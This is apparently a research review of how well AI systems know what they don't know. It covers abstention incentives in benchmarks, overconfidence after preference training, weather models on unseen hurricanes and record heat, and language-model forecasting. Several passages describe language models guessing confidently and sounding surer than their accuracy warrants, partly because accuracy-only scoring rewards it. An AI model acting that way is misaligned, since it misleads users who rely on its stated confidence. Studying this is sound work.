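With a penalty of 3, answering pays only above 75% confidence. Penalties of 1 and 9 correspond to 50% and 90%.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests. Nine graded answers as either right or wrong, and the tenth gave only slight credit for expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

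They also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers were inconsistent. Accuracy for xAI's Grok 4 dropped from 49% to 36%, but its score with a penalty of 1 for each error rose from 0.02 to 0.21. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have rejected a method that made all four more reliable. The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy alone favours answering over abstaining. Developers plausibly act on this incentive, since they compete on these scores, but the evidence for that is indirect.

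The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. When Kalai and colleagues did this, the four models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Smaller models may not follow such a rule at all. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt told them to answer only above 75% confidence, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less as the threshold rose. The wording of the prompt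 affected abstention, but the stakes hardly did. According to Moon, *I-CALM* (2026), which also states payoffs in the prompt without training the model, found that the reward for abstaining affected answers far more than the penalty for errors did.

Another objection is that many wrong answers are not guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models also repeat common human misconceptions. If a model assigns 95% to a false answer, then even with a penalty of 3 it would expect a higher score from answering than from abstaining, so better grading would not correct the error. Under new conditions, such errors are probably more common than guesses, because the outdated answer used to be right and appears often in the training text. The two-answer safeguard would also miss them, since both answers would be outdated in the same way.

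### Why the wording can be surer than the model

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model on people's preferences. Raters compare answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they prefer. This can inflate the model's confidence even if the raters care only about whether the answers are correct.

Suppose answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has 30%, and the raters reward whichever is right. If the model gives answer A with probability q, the expected reward is

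0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest at q = 1. Pretraining uses a logarithmic score instead, and the expected score, 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q), is highest at q = 0.7. Pretraining therefore favours honest probabilities, while a reward for the better answer pushes the probability towards 100%. Developers normally also penalise the model for moving too far from where it started, which limits the effect.

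Measurements are consistent with this. In OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were close to its actual accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less well afterward. Moon compared open models just before and after preference training. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose in all four model families, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the difference in calibration, so the training seems to have exaggerated the probabilities while largely preserving their order. The four families are not independent evidence, because their preference data trace back to only two sources.

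Raters may also like assured wording for its own sake. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, cite this as a likely cause of overconfident language but did not test it. To measure how well wording tracks accuracy, they had three models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages, with examples in the prompt that led the models to include phrases such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure". GPT-4o got 15% of its strongly worded answers wrong, the larger of two Llama models 39% and the smaller one 49%. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, but the Llama models' accuracy did not differ significantly with the strength of their wording.

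GPT-4o answered the same questions in Japanese and Mandarin with similar basic accuracy, about 77% and 76%. Yet 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak in Japanese, while 80% were strong in Mandarin. Its wording followed the habits linguists had documented among human speakers of each language much more than its chance of being right.

A model's stated confidence is also learned text. The model produces "90% sure" word by word, like the rest of its output, and pretraining does not force the number to match the probability the model computes for the answer. In Moon's tests, stated confidence was nearly always close to the maximum. When it exceeded the required threshold, the models answered only about 6 percentage points more often than when it fell short.

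Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, looked for the cause of overconfidence inside Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They used 450 short stories with a simple logical answer. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one. A careful speaker, asked whether it is in the blue box, would say that it might be. In the 300 stories with uncertain answers like this, the model's answers were wrongly certain 14% of the time when it expressed confidence through its choice of words, and 27% when it could reply "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave the top score in 80% of these stories.

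The researchers then used a transcoder, a tool that breaks the activity of a network's layers into separate features, to see which features led to answers that expressed certainty or uncertainty. A small group of features produced the uncertain answers. Suppressing the 20 most important of these cut correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to zero. When the researchers suppressed the 20 leading certainty features instead, the model still expressed certainty in 100% of the cases where it was right to do so. The model therefore appears to express certainty by default, unless a few dedicated features override it.

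Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected up to 32 of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 failures to abstain, but only 1 of 241 wrong numerical ratings. Even a threefold boost barely moved the ratings from 5.

If the same mechanism operates more widely, a model will sound sure about an unfamiliar case unless something in that case activates the uncertainty features. Mazzaccara and colleagues tested one small model, with its reasoning mode off. Their stories contained every clue needed to see that the answer was open, but a question about a change the model has no information on contains no such clue.

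### Why calibration on old cases is not enough

A correction based on a model's measured overconfidence can work on past cases but fail when the mix of cases changes, because calibration depends on which cases are counted.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the model that reported 94% confidence on every answer looked well calibrated because only ten of the cases were rare. If half of them were rare, its overall accuracy would drop to 57.5% and it would be overconfident by more than 36 points, even though its accuracy on each kind of case would be unchanged.

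A model's confidence can't respond when conditions change. Suppose a model predicts with 90% confidence that people with a certain profile like Twitter, and 90% of them do. If the share falls to 40% after Twitter is sold, the model still computes 90% for the same profile, so the entire 50-point fall in accuracy becomes overconfidence. Conformal intervals, which set the width of a predicted range from past errors, also assume that new cases resemble old ones.

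Moon shows how much the choice of past cases for calibration matters, even when the world has not changed. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to yes. Moon then adjusted these probabilities to match accuracy on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and let the model answer only when the adjusted probability was above 75%. On PopQA, from which Moon had drawn equal numbers of questions at every level of popularity, this rule let through 29% of the answers and scored worse than never answering. The reverse was safer. Probabilities adjusted on PopQA were too cautious for TriviaQA, but using them with a 50% threshold still scored better than telling the models to answer or abstain. Someone who expects harder cases would do better to calibrate on hard ones.

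### Training models to abstain

Training the model itself might make it cautious more generally, but results so far are mixed. According to Moon's review, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) found that a single model trained to read the penalty from its prompt responded only weakly to it. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better and beat a fixed confidence cutoff when the penalty was high. Che and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning with abstention as an option can produce a model that abstains on everything.

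Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 TriviaQA questions to answer only when its adjusted probability of being right was higher than a stated threshold of 50% or 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a threshold not used in training, although it should answer more questions when the threshold is lower. At 75%, also not used in training, it answered 1% and scored no better than a model that never answers.

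The model's habit of withholding answers was also easy to disrupt. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered at the 75% threshold from 1% to more than 93%. Training on four thresholds instead of two made the model answer fewer questions as the threshold rose (64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%), but adding the same sentence undid the habit again.

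Another version of the training targeted stated confidence. Two of the three resulting models reported 29% for almost every answer, which reduced overconfidence on average but did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Both methods worked better on a different open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Before training to abstain, that model scored worse at the 75% threshold, which was not used in training, than it would have by never answering. After training, it scored better than never answering, though this result comes from a single training run and 500 questions.

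Half of Moon's main test questions came from PopQA, which the training had not used. On 300 questions from a third collection, the trained OLMo model abstained every time at the 75% and 90% thresholds, which avoided errors but left every question unanswered. All of these were short factual questions with settled answers, so the tests cover obscure facts but not changed conditions. The training would probably not help with changed conditions, because its targets were based on how often the model had answered old questions correctly. If the correct answer to one of those questions changed, the question would still count as one the model should answer, because the model used to get it right.

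## Weather models tested on extremes they had not seen

Weather forecasting allows a cleaner test of extrapolation than trivia questions or opinion polls. Instruments record the outcome within days. Researchers can remove the extremes from a training set, retrain the model and test how well it forecasts one. They can also compare it with a physics-based forecast, which solves equations of atmospheric motion that apply to record temperatures as well as ordinary ones. If the physics-based forecast gets an extreme right and the AI model doesn't, the extreme was not simply unpredictable. Because the laws of physics stay the same, these tests are much more relevant to rare events than to new regimes.

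### Removing the strongest hurricanes

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could forecast the strongest hurricanes when its training data included only weak ones. The model was FourCastNet, a neural network that takes 20 variables describing the global atmosphere and predicts their values six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast to several days. The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

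Stronger tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) have lower air pressure at their centres, so Sun and colleagues removed every training sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This cut a quarter of the data and was roughly equivalent to deleting all storms above Category 2. For a control set, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept every strong storm. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, using 51 slightly different starting conditions for each storm.

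One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a single day in 2023. Networks trained on the full data or the control set forecast this strengthening about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts predicted a pressure below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5. In all 255 forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first, recovered slowly and stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, which would make it a moderate Category 3 storm.

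The other storms gave similar results. When a forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the network strengthened the storm at first, but the strengthening almost stopped near the limit of the training data. When the forecast began a day after that point, the network weakened the storm towards pressures within the range of its training data. No forecast reached the lowest pressures observed. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable and about to break down.

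Sun and colleagues note that the model gave "no signal that its forecast is inaccurate". Forecasters often run a model many times from slightly different starting points and treat agreement among the runs as a sign of certainty. For Lee, all 255 runs predicted a storm that was far too weak. This suggests that the model's confidence did not drop, but FourCastNet doesn't report probabilities that could be checked for calibration.

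The usual checks would not have exposed the problem either. The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, on Category 1 and 2 storms and on the paths of the strongest storms. Shrinkage may partly explain why all the networks underestimated Category 5 storms to some extent. But the control networks had the same design, training method and amount of data, so the missing storms must have caused the much larger error in the networks trained without them.

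Removing strong storms from only one ocean basin in the training data worsened forecasts far less. Networks trained without the strong storms of the Western Pacific, or without those of the North Atlantic, still forecast strengthening for every test storm in the affected basin, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. The networks evidently learned something about strong storms that carried over between basins, even though the inputs implicitly reveal location and so they could have learned separate rules for each.

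The knowledge that carried over was specific to tropical storms. Even the training set with no strong tropical cyclones contained plenty of storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but these did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing water vapour, while storms at middle latitudes draw on contrasts between warm and cold air and can combine very low pressure with light winds. The model had therefore seen pressures of 970 hPa in training, but not together with the other conditions found in a strong tropical cyclone, much like the 50-year-old patient who was within the overall age range but outside the hull.

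One proposed remedy is to make models obey physical laws. Sun and colleagues checked a balance between wind and pressure that real tropical cyclones approximately satisfy. Within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, networks trained with strong storms violated this balance about as much as networks trained without them, yet forecast the storms far better. Enforcing the balance might therefore do little to make up for missing examples.

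The experiment covers one kind of extreme and one network, which Sun and colleagues chose partly because it needed little enough computing power to train 25 times. They expect other models to have the same weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but nobody has repeated the test on the newest ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones, with more favourable results. The two models in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than worldwide. These results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues because the evaluation did not involve removing strong cyclones from the training data.

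### Record heat, cold and wind

Retraining a large model many times takes a lot of computing, so other researchers look for real extremes that were already missing from the training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used ERA5 to find the highest and lowest values for each location and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case on land in 2020 that broke one of these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave can account for many of these cases, because it covers many locations and lasts for days.

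Zhang and colleagues tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, against HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over all cases, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. On record-breaking cases, HRES was better for heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length. Results for 2018 were similar. The AI models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit cap near the most extreme value in the training data. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

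Several later papers dispute the idea of a cap. All three AI models in that comparison give a single value for each place and time. A model trained to minimise squared error is pushed towards predicting the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one way the weather could develop. When researchers select only the cases that turned out extreme, even a perfect forecast of the average will look too low.

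Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, use an example that makes this easy to calculate. The old record is 40 °C, and tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. A forecast of 41 °C is right on average over many such days. Now keep only the days on which the temperature exceeds some threshold u. On those days, the forecast is too low by an average of

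σ × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (u − μ) / σ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. On average, the forecast is 0.3 °C too low on days that break the record, 1.5 °C too low on days that break it by more than 2 °C, and 2.4 °C too low on days that break it by more than 3 °C. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecast has no cap and could not be improved.

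This is the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster judged only on days when an extreme occurred does best by always predicting one, because nobody counts the false alarms. Selecting only those days weakens the evidence for a cap, but it doesn't explain why HRES did better than the AI models, since HRES was judged the same way.

How often each model forecasts records provides a likely explanation. Zhang is also a co-author of a follow-up, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which compared HRES with three AI models on records in 2022. For every 100 heat records that occurred, its figures imply the following counts:

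| Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES correctly forecast far more records than any AI model, but it also raised far more false alarms. It generally came first on a score based only on days with records, which ignores those false alarms. On a score that includes every day and emphasises values beyond the record, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer forecast lengths. That score is also biased, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. A city deciding whether to open cooling centres might well want misses to count more than false alarms.

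Zhang and colleagues anticipated the objection that HRES won only by forecasting more extremes. They also compared cases in which the forecasts from both HRES and GraphCast exceeded the record, and HRES still had smaller errors. In another test, they shifted each model's forecasts up or down to vary how readily it predicted a record. When the two models caught the same share of records, HRES raised fewer false alarms. These checks answer the objection fairly well.

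Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, reached a different result by converting each single forecast value into a set of probabilities. For each model and location, they worked out which outcomes tended to follow higher and lower forecasts, then scored the resulting probabilities on all days. Forecasts from GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than those from HRES in most settings, including at record thresholds. The conversion used the same data as the scoring, so the scores measure how much information the forecasts contained, not how well anyone could have used it in advance. In the 2022 comparison, no model was consistently best after a similar conversion.

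The choice of reference data also matters. Zhang and colleagues mainly checked the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's own starting estimates of the weather, a common practice intended to be fair to both. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. For two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when checked against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when ECMWF's estimates were the reference. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either reference. The evidence that AI models are worse on records is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

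### Forecasts that give probabilities

Much of the dispute goes away if physics-based and AI models both forecast probabilities. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble runs its model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. If ten runs predict a record, the ensemble gives it a 20% chance. Newer AI models also produce many possible outcomes, and they are trained to match the whole distribution instead of only its average, so they can give a record a meaningful probability even when their average forecast falls short of it.

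*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the ECMWF ensemble on forecasts of record heat over land in 2022. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between an event's forecast probability and its outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if it did not). The score includes every day, so both false alarms and misses raise it. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% lower than the ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower.

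Their probabilities also closely matched how often records occurred. About 97 records occurred for every 100 that WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied, and 94 to 96 for every 100 that WeatherGen's implied. The physics-based ensemble gave records too little probability, with as many as 148 occurring for every 100 it implied. Totals can match because errors in different places cancel, but Wessel and colleagues also found that the forecast intensities of extremes were reliable. This good calibration counts against any general claim that AI models become overconfident on rare events.

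Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every run of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI models. This comparison again includes only record-breaking days, so it is weaker evidence than the Brier score. A standard statistical correction reduced the ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%, but its Brier score was still worse than those of the AI models.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, and extended the comparison to cold and wind. Their score covers the chance and size of a record and, like the Brier score, includes every day. In two-day forecasts, the AI systems beat the ECMWF ensemble by 18% to 34% on heat and 34% to 41% on cold. On wind, three of them did better by 16% to 19%, while GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was 29% worse. The advantages generally narrowed in longer forecasts.

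The lead on heat grew to between 55% and 62% for temperatures that beat the record by at least two standard deviations of the local maxima for that month. This is limited evidence of extrapolation, because only 28 cases on land were that extreme, and most of the gain came from days without such a record, when the physics-based ensemble had overestimated the chance of one. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the ensemble's. Giving low probability to events that don't happen is a real skill, but it is different from forecasting the worst heat when it comes. For cold records that extreme, all four AI systems did improve on the ensemble's forecasts of the cases that occurred.

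The results for probabilities also depend on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's estimates, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The two AI models scored clearly better than the physics-based model when judged against ECMWF's estimates, on which they had trained, but their results against ERA5 were mixed. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, a more independent check, the AI models improved the Brier score for records by 7% to 19%. Still, about half of the station records were hotter than any forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

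Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic models to face similar difficulties because they learn from the same historical data. In the later results for record heat, these models had no such disadvantage compared with physics-based ensembles. Physics World reports that Zhang's group is now running its own tests of probabilistic models.

### When a record is not an extrapolation

Accurate forecasts of record-breaking weather are weaker evidence of extrapolation than they seem, because a temperature that breaks a record in London may be ordinary in Seville. Many AI weather models are trained on data from the whole globe and scale each variable by its worldwide average and spread, so a local record can lie well within the range of values in the training data. The experiment with single ocean basins shows that examples from elsewhere can make up for missing local ones if the weather works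 in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues mention the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well, as a possible case of this.

Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to the years up to 2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 that made the 2022 forecasts had trained on data through 2021. Some of these records may therefore have been cooler than local temperatures in its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only records that beat every year through 2021. They caution, however, that a new local record may resemble conditions elsewhere, and that the atmosphere can be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record.

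The hurricane experiment is the stronger test of extrapolation because it removed comparable storms across the whole tropics from the training data. It shows that a model can fail badly when its training data contains nothing similar. The record-heat studies show that AI models can give well-calibrated probabilities for events that are rare in one place, but Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out limits on how well the models handle events beyond the training data.

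All these studies measure models, not the people who use them. Wessel and colleagues point out that weather services correct raw forecasts statistically, combine them with other models' forecasts and have meteorologists review them. If a model forecasts a Category 3 storm when a Category 5 is coming, the error might mislead emergency planners, or a meteorologist might catch it first. Sun and colleagues suggest looking for early signs that a model is failing, which would give the meteorologist a warning to act on.

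## Language models tested on unfamiliar tasks and future events

Sun and colleagues could delete every strong hurricane from a weather model's training data, but outsiders can't do the same with a leading language model because its developer does not disclose the training text. They have to create unfamiliar cases by changing the rules of a known task, inventing a new task, or asking about events after the knowledge cutoff.

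*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested whether classifiers' confidence stayed reliable on data that differed more and more from their training data, such as rotated or blurred images. Accuracy fell and calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, got worse. Temperature scaling worked on familiar data but did poorly as the shift grew. Averaging several separately trained networks worked best under larger shifts, though it didn't prevent the decline.

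### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

A model that has learned how to add should still be able to add in a different number base. The sum 35 + 46 is 81 in ordinary arithmetic and 82 in base 9, where carrying starts at nine instead of ten. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared models on standard and altered versions of the same tasks. It tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, all among the leading models of the time, on 11 altered tasks, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023).

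The models did substantially worse on the altered versions, even when they wrote out their reasoning, though they mostly beat random guessing. In a separate check of whether each model had understood the new rule, GPT-4 usually passed, so misunderstood instructions can't explain most of its drop in performance.

Reasoning models are trained further with rewards for correct answers, which might teach them to apply rules more flexibly. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained this way. When the problems' rules were changed to contradict fact, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The paper concludes that on such problems models "consistently default to reciting memorized knowledge". "Consistently" seems too strong, since the larger model still got 41% of the altered problems right.

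A drop like this could also mean the altered problems were harder. *MemoReason* (2026) criticizes earlier tests built on invented documents for this reason. Some compared an invented dataset with a different factual one, and others rewrote the passages, which can move the evidence or change the steps needed to reach the answer. MemoReason keeps the task the same and replaces familiar names with fictitious ones. Researchers can then check whether a model that fails on the fictitious version could answer the factual one from memory.

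GPT-4 and a 7-billion-parameter model are not good guides to the leading models of 2026. The best hint is o1-preview, which did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones in the tests by McCoy and colleagues, except on harder versions of the tasks.

All these results concern accuracy, but Mazzaccara and colleagues also provide a little evidence about confidence. Besides their stories about hidden objects, they asked Qwen3-4B about 70 probable actions and 70 improbable ones. When asked whether someone could chop a carrot using a sword, the model replied that "it's certainly possible". Its replies became less certain when the researchers strengthened the features that express uncertainty. For probable actions the effect levelled off at once, but for improbable ones it kept growing with the strength of the boost. The model may therefore represent an action as unusual internally even when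 its wording doesn't show it. The evidence is weak, though, because a person really could chop a carrot with a sword.

### Games with unknown rules

The tasks in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, are much less familiar than tasks with one changed rule. They are interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. At release, the best score among leading models was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

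The 62.7% score comes from the harness the foundation uses for every developer, which is the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that included OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available. A model's apparent inability to handle new situations can therefore be partly due to the software around it.

These scores contradict the blanket claim that language models can't handle novelty. But it is unclear how new the games still were by September, because developers had had six months to practise on similar ones, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they did. Either practice or better general ability would raise the score.

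The games also give players feedback, which is probably a more important difference from estimating a poll result. A player who misjudges a rule sees the result of the next move and can adjust, while a model that estimates a president's approval after a crisis gets no feedback until somebody runs a survey. The game scores don't measure how sure a model was of its moves.

### Forecasts without the news

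Training text can't contain the outcomes of events after a model's knowledge cutoff, so forecasting them removes one doubt about whether the task is new to the model. It is also natural to ask for these forecasts as probabilities, which accuracy alone can't assess. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 60%. Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. Both expect the event to happen, so both are right 60% of the time, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40 (lower is better).

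Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events. All the questions closed in October or November 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. The models received only each question, its description, and an instruction to be calibrated.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Errors above 90% confidence |
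|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.4% |

The accuracy is unimpressive, because a forecaster who always answered no would have got 60% right. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.5 points for Claude and by 9 to 16 points for the others, though Claude's gap could be due to chance, since there were only 300 questions. Nel's figures also imply that the models' confidence averaged only 2 to 7 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so it did little to show which answers were right.

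Nel's main measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group forecasts by stated probability, find the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The ECE was 0.120 for Claude and 0.395 for GPT-5.2, which used extended reasoning. Nel concludes that such reasoning makes calibration worse.

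This conclusion probably rests on a misinterpreted prompt. The models were asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 evidently reported its confidence in whichever answer it chose, since it answered "no" 231 times and gave a probability below 50% only once. Nel's calculation treated a "no" with 95% confidence as a 95% forecast of "yes". DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen show the same mismatch to a lesser degree, while Claude's answers and probabilities mostly agree. The figures in the table largely avoid the problem because they count 5% and 95% as equally confident. They still show overconfidence, but much less than the headline numbers do.

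Results by topic offer limited evidence on whether confidence falls on harder questions. Claude got only 4 of 11 cryptocurrency questions right, yet its Brier score on them was 0.240, slightly better than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50% every time. With seven wrong answers, it could have scored this well only if its confidence in them averaged about 61% or less. On 19 questions about whether public figures would mention particular words, Claude got 10 right but was far too confident, with a Brier score of 0.357. Its caution evidently varied by topic, but the groups are too small to show why.

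### Forecasts with news and market prices

Yang and colleagues gave 23 models the same news reports and current market prices for 1,367 events on the prediction market Kalshi that resolved before 11 October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.04, which was better than the market prices' 0.069. Weaker models had ECEs from 0.06 to 0.2. GPT-5's Brier score of 0.184 was about the same as the market's 0.187.

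These models were much better calibrated than Nel's, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of news because the two tests used different models and questions, and 76% of the events in the second were sports. The prices could also explain much of the good calibration, since a model that repeats a price is as well calibrated as the market. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) argues that effective search is perhaps the most important part of forecasting, so giving every model the same material makes the task much easier. It also criticizes popular tests for including questions of little practical use, such as the ratings of chess players and the rankings of podcasts.

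Models seem to struggle with recent news. Several leading models forecast better than the market well before an event, but in the final hours the market reacted faster and became more accurate. Yang and colleagues also cite two studies in which models forecast less accurately as time passed, even when they could retrieve news articles.

In another test, Yang and colleagues asked models about 100 events from before their cutoffs. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to remember. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recognise events on every topic, but almost all their answers about weather and politics were false. Many of these questions were about a temperature or an approval rating on a single day, the kind of fact that seldom appears in training text. So models differ in whether they claim to remember rare facts they don't have.

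### Tournaments against people

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a regularly updated test of 1,000 questions whose answers are unknown when forecasters submit their predictions. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, clearly beat the best models at first. By July 2026, the gap had probably closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

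De Neufville (2026) points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity here means the two groups' results are statistically indistinguishable. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. Good Judgment, whose business is superforecasting and which therefore has an interest in the answer, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. Its argument still deserves attention, because the forecasts of an AI system that relies on market prices will move whenever the market does, including when the market overreacts to news.

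On 5 September 2026, a bot called laertes became the first AI system to win a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament on a public forecasting platform. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The runner-up was Mantic, a London startup that adapts other companies' models for forecasting, as CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reports. The ranking was not very stable. On the 20 August leaderboard that de Neufville reproduces, Mantic was fifth and people were second and third.

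*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 lead is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

These results are strong evidence that AI systems do not forecast new events much worse than skilled people do. They are weaker evidence about confidence, because a leaderboard combines accuracy and calibration in one score. A bot's probabilities may also differ considerably from those of the model inside it. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning developers average several forecasts, adjust the result for calibration and keep it between a set minimum and maximum. A person who asks a chatbot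 for a probability gets none of these corrections unless the product includes them.

### Growth that suddenly stops

Forecasting tournaments include few upheavals because such events are rare. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) produce them in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations grow, trade and fight. Models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury at later turns. They give five figures for each quantity, including a 10th percentile, which the outcome should fall below only 10% of the time. At the longest ranges, 180 to 210 turns ahead, about half of the treasury outcomes fell below the models' 10th percentile. The nine models examined most closely answered questions about the report almost perfectly, so misreading it can't explain much of their error.

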